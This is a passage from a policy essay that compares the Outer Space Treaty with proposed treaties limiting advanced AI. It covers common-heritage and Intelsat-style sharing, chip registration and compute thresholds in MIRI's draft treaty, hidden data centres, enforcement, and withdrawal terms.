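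### What is already too late to ban in advance

Khan's worry that AI is already everywhere applies to only some proposed limits. Governments can no longer ban in advance the use of AI for mass surveillance or for helping to choose military targets. The US military began using AI to pick out objects in drone footage in 2017, under Project Maven. Hackers already use AI agents to break into networks, and AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones.

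Governments could still restrict AI systems that are already in use, as they did with land mines after armies had laid millions of them. But governments would be asking armed forces and companies to give up tools they rely on, and the Outer Space Treaty offers no example of that.

Two candidates from the table remain, AI control of nuclear launches and superintelligence. No government is known to have given AI that control, and OpenAI, for one, still describes superintelligence as a future development. Superintelligence may be close, but nobody can say how close without an agreed definition. In 1963, by contrast, the US and Soviet governments could be sure what a bomb in orbit was and that they had not put one there.

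### Could AI belong to everyone?

The other idea people take from space law is that some things belong to all of humanity. In *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, Bird (2025) distinguishes two phrases that are easy to confuse. "Province of all mankind", the phrase in the Outer Space Treaty, describes activities. Every country may explore and use space, and those that do should share what they learn. "Common heritage of mankind" describes things, such as minerals, and usually comes with an international body to manage them and a duty to share money or technology as well as knowledge.

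Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the deep seabed as common heritage in 1967 because he feared that a few rich countries would take all its minerals. The 1979 Moon Agreement applied the same principle to the Moon. Its parties were supposed to set up a system for managing lunar resources and sharing the benefits, with special regard for developing countries and those that had contributed to exploration, but they never did. Bird counts only seventeen parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Meanwhile, 47 countries had joined the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles from 2020 under which members share scientific data and may extract resources without sharing the proceeds.

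Detailed plans to make AI common heritage in the legal sense are hard to find. Harding comes closest when she praises the treaty for making space belong to the world, but she does not propose common ownership of AI or a body to run it. The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and others have signed since 2017, call for superintelligence to be developed "for the benefit of all humanity". This is closer to the treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" than to common heritage, because it states a purpose without giving anyone a share.

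An obvious objection to such a plan is that it would take something from the companies that make AI models at great expense and own most of the chips that run them. Declaring that the Moon belongs to everyone takes nothing from anyone, because nobody made it. One reply is that the models depend on text that millions of people wrote, and that nobody yet owns a superintelligence. Another is that common heritage has always involved things that people make, since minerals on the seabed are worthless until somebody builds the machines to fetch them.

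The last reply actually supports the objection. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention included a duty to hand over mining technology, and the Reagan administration refused to join. In 1994 governments dropped that duty along with limits on production, and more industrialised countries then signed up. These countries could accept that the minerals belonged to everyone, but not that their companies' technology did, and with AI there is little to share except the technology.

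Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites, avoided this problem by having members buy their shares of the benefits. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. According to Forethought, members contributed capital and paid for the service, and in return received a share of the profits and access to the technical information. Votes depended on how much each member used the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the vote and, under the original rules, could not fall below 50.5 percent, but major decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over some of its allies. The network covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. New rules capped the American vote at 40 percent in 1973, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after the end of the Cold War and under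 pressure from competitors.

An Intelsat for AI would give allied governments a stake without taking anything from the companies that built the technology, if those companies sold their work or won contracts. It would be harder to set up than Intelsat was, because governments had paid for much of the early satellite research and the American government controlled every American launcher. AI is mostly controlled by private companies and has more military uses. Forethought therefore suggests starting with a few close allies, though it recognises that including China could reduce the risk of a race or a war.

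Intelsat cannot replace the Outer Space Treaty as a model for a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban would have to get enemies to leave something alone, as the treaty did. Intelsat shared the gains from a technology among friendly countries that wanted to build it. The United States created it partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which set up a small rival network in 1971.

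## Could an AI ban be checked and enforced?

Governments could probably check a ban on large-scale AI training for a few years, because such training needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Enforcing the ban against the United States or China would be much harder. The Outer Space Treaty offers little guidance on either problem. As Blount points out, Article IV limits arms in orbit but gives the parties no agreed way to check on one another there.

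### How the space treaty managed without inspectors

Governments relied instead on national technical means, which are a state's own tools, chiefly satellites, for watching other states from outside their territory. The Soviet Union had made this possible when Sputnik flew over countries around the world and none of them objected. Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing that space was free to cross. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade each superpower from interfering with the other's means of verification. According to Blount, this ended up protecting satellites in general, because nobody could be certain which ones were used for verification.

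A rocket launch is hard to miss, but a photograph of the launch pad doesn't show whether the rocket's satellite contains a warhead. This uncertainty was a weakness, but it was tolerable in 1967 because only two or three countries could launch satellites, so there were few to watch, and Washington thought that a few hidden bombs would matter little.

No government is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the treaty was signed. But the treaty has no body to settle disputes, so each government decides for itself what counts as a breach. The United States leniently ruled that the Soviet partial-orbit rocket was not a breach, which avoided a crisis but left a gap in the ban. Blount reports that China now appears to have a similar system, which releases a hypersonic missile for the last part of the flight.

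The most serious allegation so far came in February 2024, when the US government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV and call on countries not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

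Even if the allegation is true, Russia will not have broken Article IV until it places the weapon in orbit. The international lawyer Louisa Handel-Mazzetti explains in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) that the article covers placing and stationing weapons, but not using them. If a missile carried a warhead up and detonated it immediately, other rules would apply. Another reported Russian weapon would scatter hundreds of thousands of pellets through Starlink's orbits. Handel-Mazzetti argues that it could count as a weapon of mass destruction because of how many satellites it would disable, but the treaty doesn't define the term.

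In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call the treaty "a weak legal instrument" that depends on goodwill and has no real means of enforcement. They are not arms control specialists, and they still consider the treaty the best option available. They also raise the possibility that major powers already have nuclear weapons in orbit. This is speculative, as they admit, but a treaty with inspections would make it easier to rule out.

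Sandler thinks regular meetings of the parties could fix some of this. The parties could agree on what "weapons of mass destruction" and "placement" mean, and their decisions would guide how everyone reads the treaty, without a formal amendment. These meetings would be similar to the rule-making body that Khan wanted for AI. But they would work by consensus, so a government accused of a breach could block any interpretation that went against it, much as Russia did in the Security Council.

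### The case against an AI equivalent

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is a sharp recent attack on an AI treaty. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They make one claim about verification and another about politics, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

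One argument is that an AI ban could not be verified because inspectors would have nothing to count. A missile treaty works by counting missiles and capping their number. According to this argument, the resources that matter in AI are computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and governments cannot inspect or cap any of them. The same model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and part of a protein design in one day, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

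The political claim is that China would cheat while the United States complied, because American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home and the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone down. Dodge and Hochberg compare such cheating with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear agreements.

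The Treaty of Versailles shows why the two claims need separate answers. Other governments knew that Germany was rearming and did nothing. Better inspections would not have helped, because those governments lacked the will to act. An AI treaty could fail in the same way even if every chip were monitored.

The verification claim also fits badly with what Dodge and Hochberg recommend. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, and to control "the chips already in the wild". Someone would have to find out where those chips are and who is using them, which is most of what an inspector would do. They acknowledge that chips get past current controls, citing three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If smuggling on that scale defeats a treaty, it is a serious problem for their policy too.

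### Checking chips instead of software

MIRI's draft treaty avoids most of the verification problem by asking a different question. Inspectors would not try to work out whether somebody was using a model for good or ill. They would check whether anybody was training a powerful new one. Scher and colleagues base the limits on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
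- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum for a new model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

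To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored building. The cutoff is based on how long training would take. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ training operations a second under good conditions, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations, which a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross by accident. Someone trying to cheat with 16 chips would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

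Countries would have to register their chips within 120 days, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. At the registered sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the declarations were accurate. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. New chips would be fairly easy to track from the factory, since one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

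This is a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to count, but it is incomplete. Scher and colleagues accept that checking how people use an existing model is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. They thought this mattered less in August 2025, when models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, so inspectors might have to look at what the permitted models are doing, which Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible.

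The draft also restricts research, since better methods would let people train dangerous models with fewer chips. Inspectors would have to monitor people rather than equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and propose interviews, auditors inside risky organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Inspectors might still miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers, although a large secret project would probably leak.

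Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would have drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that a private company in control of a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom, but this argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

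### Falling costs and hidden sites

The limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without telling the inspectors. If the factor were six, the same hundredfold drop would take about two and a half years.

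The ban on research is supposed to slow this down, and the treaty's technical body could lower the limits. Its director could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Sudden advances are harder to handle. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. If efficiency triples each year, a treaty signed a year later would need a limit a third as high to give the same protection.

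Hidden sites are a more immediate problem. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly groups of chips could reach the forbidden level and how easily governments could find them.

| Number of H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
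| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

The largest data centres would be hard to hide. Each H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need the electricity supply of a small city, with power lines that satellites can see. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, but inspectors could visit the smelters. The harder problem is that an operator could break the limit at a registered data centre in an afternoon, so these sites would need continuous monitoring rather than occasional visits.

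The middle of the table is more worrying, because a site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and could complete a forbidden run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China already, enough for at least a hundred such sites. The draft gives countries 120 days to register everything, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest groups of chips is expected to take two years.

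One hidden run at the limit would not be a disaster, though, because the limit is deliberately low. A run a hundred times larger would take those 1,000 chips more than three years. A cheat would need about 10,000 chips to finish it in four months, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site that big. So the scheme looks workable at first, but its margin for error shrinks every year as methods improve. Orbital bombs did not pose this problem, because lifting a heavy warhead into orbit still takes a large rocket.

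### Keeping data centres out of bunkers

A more modest way to address hidden sites would be for countries to agree not to put data centres on submarines or in bunkers. Barnett and Scher (2025) raise this idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as a research question, not a worked-out proposal. The question concerns a scenario in which rival governments hold back because each can see the other's AI projects and could sabotage them. That restraint would break down if one side could train a powerful model where nobody could see or reach it.

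A ban on large underground data centres is the closest parallel in AI to Article IV, because it would restrict where countries may put something physical. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch would also restrict placement, but satellites cannot detect what software a command system runs. They might well detect the digging, power lines and waste heat of a large underground data centre. The ban would also come early, since Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI sites probably don't exist yet, but may once governments see what is at stake. Companies already keep ordinary servers in old bunkers, so the ban would need to apply only above a minimum size.

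The ban's purpose would differ from that of Article IV, however. A model trained underground is no more dangerous than the same model trained in a warehouse, so the ban would only keep AI projects visible and open to attack, so that other agreements or threats could work. Governments might also be reluctant to accept it, because armed forces that depend on AI will want to protect their data centres from missiles. The more they depend on AI, the more they would be giving up, so governments that want this rule have good reason to agree on it soon.

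### Punishment and exit

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents.

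The Council is the treaty's weak point. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. It would also have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block one on its own territory. The treaty would build in the same problem as Russia's veto. The system might work well against a smaller country, but the only real penalty for either leading power would be action by the other, which means sanctions, sabotage or an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

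Scher and colleagues would reply that both governments would sign only if they believed superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case neither would gain by cheating. That is the best answer to Dodge and Hochberg's political claim, but it depends on both governments holding that belief for decades. A new leader, or engineers who thought they could control superintelligence, could change a government's mind.

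A government that changed its mind might prefer to leave openly. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice but no reason. MIRI's draft keeps the notice period but sets much tougher terms. A country could leave only if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to destroy its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or send them abroad, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make leaving almost pointless, as intended, but they might also deter governments from joining.

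In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes making it easier to leave than MIRI's draft does. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing used for training, and that a country outside the agreement then gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice to let members respond before the outsider overtakes them. MIRI's draft requires twelve months to allow time for removing the departing country's chips. If the chips stayed, its data centres could exceed the limit within hours of its leaving, so a long notice period would do little to stop it from getting ahead.

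Finke also asks how an agreement should end if it succeeds. None of the arms and environmental treaties he examined sets a goal that would end the whole treaty once achieved. He suggests a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. An end date would probably make the agreement easier to sign, but companies could use the wait to prepare to race, and would lobby hard as the date approached.

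The policy researcher David Manheim proposed in October 2026 that countries should punish any gain from defection. The punishment might have to be severe if cheats are unlikely to be caught. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *G*, and that the other countries catch the cheat with probability *p*, take away the gain and add a penalty *P*. The cheat should expect a net loss if *pP* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. The penalty must therefore be larger than the gain if the chance of getting caught is one in two, and more than nine times as large as the gain if the chance is one in ten.

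The gain from cheating, *G*, was close to zero for orbital bombs, so the superpowers could manage with poor detection and no agreed penalty. For a superintelligence that its owner could control, *G* might be enormous, and the owner might become too powerful for anyone to punish. Other countries would therefore have to impose penalties early, for hiding chips or refusing an inspection, while they still could.
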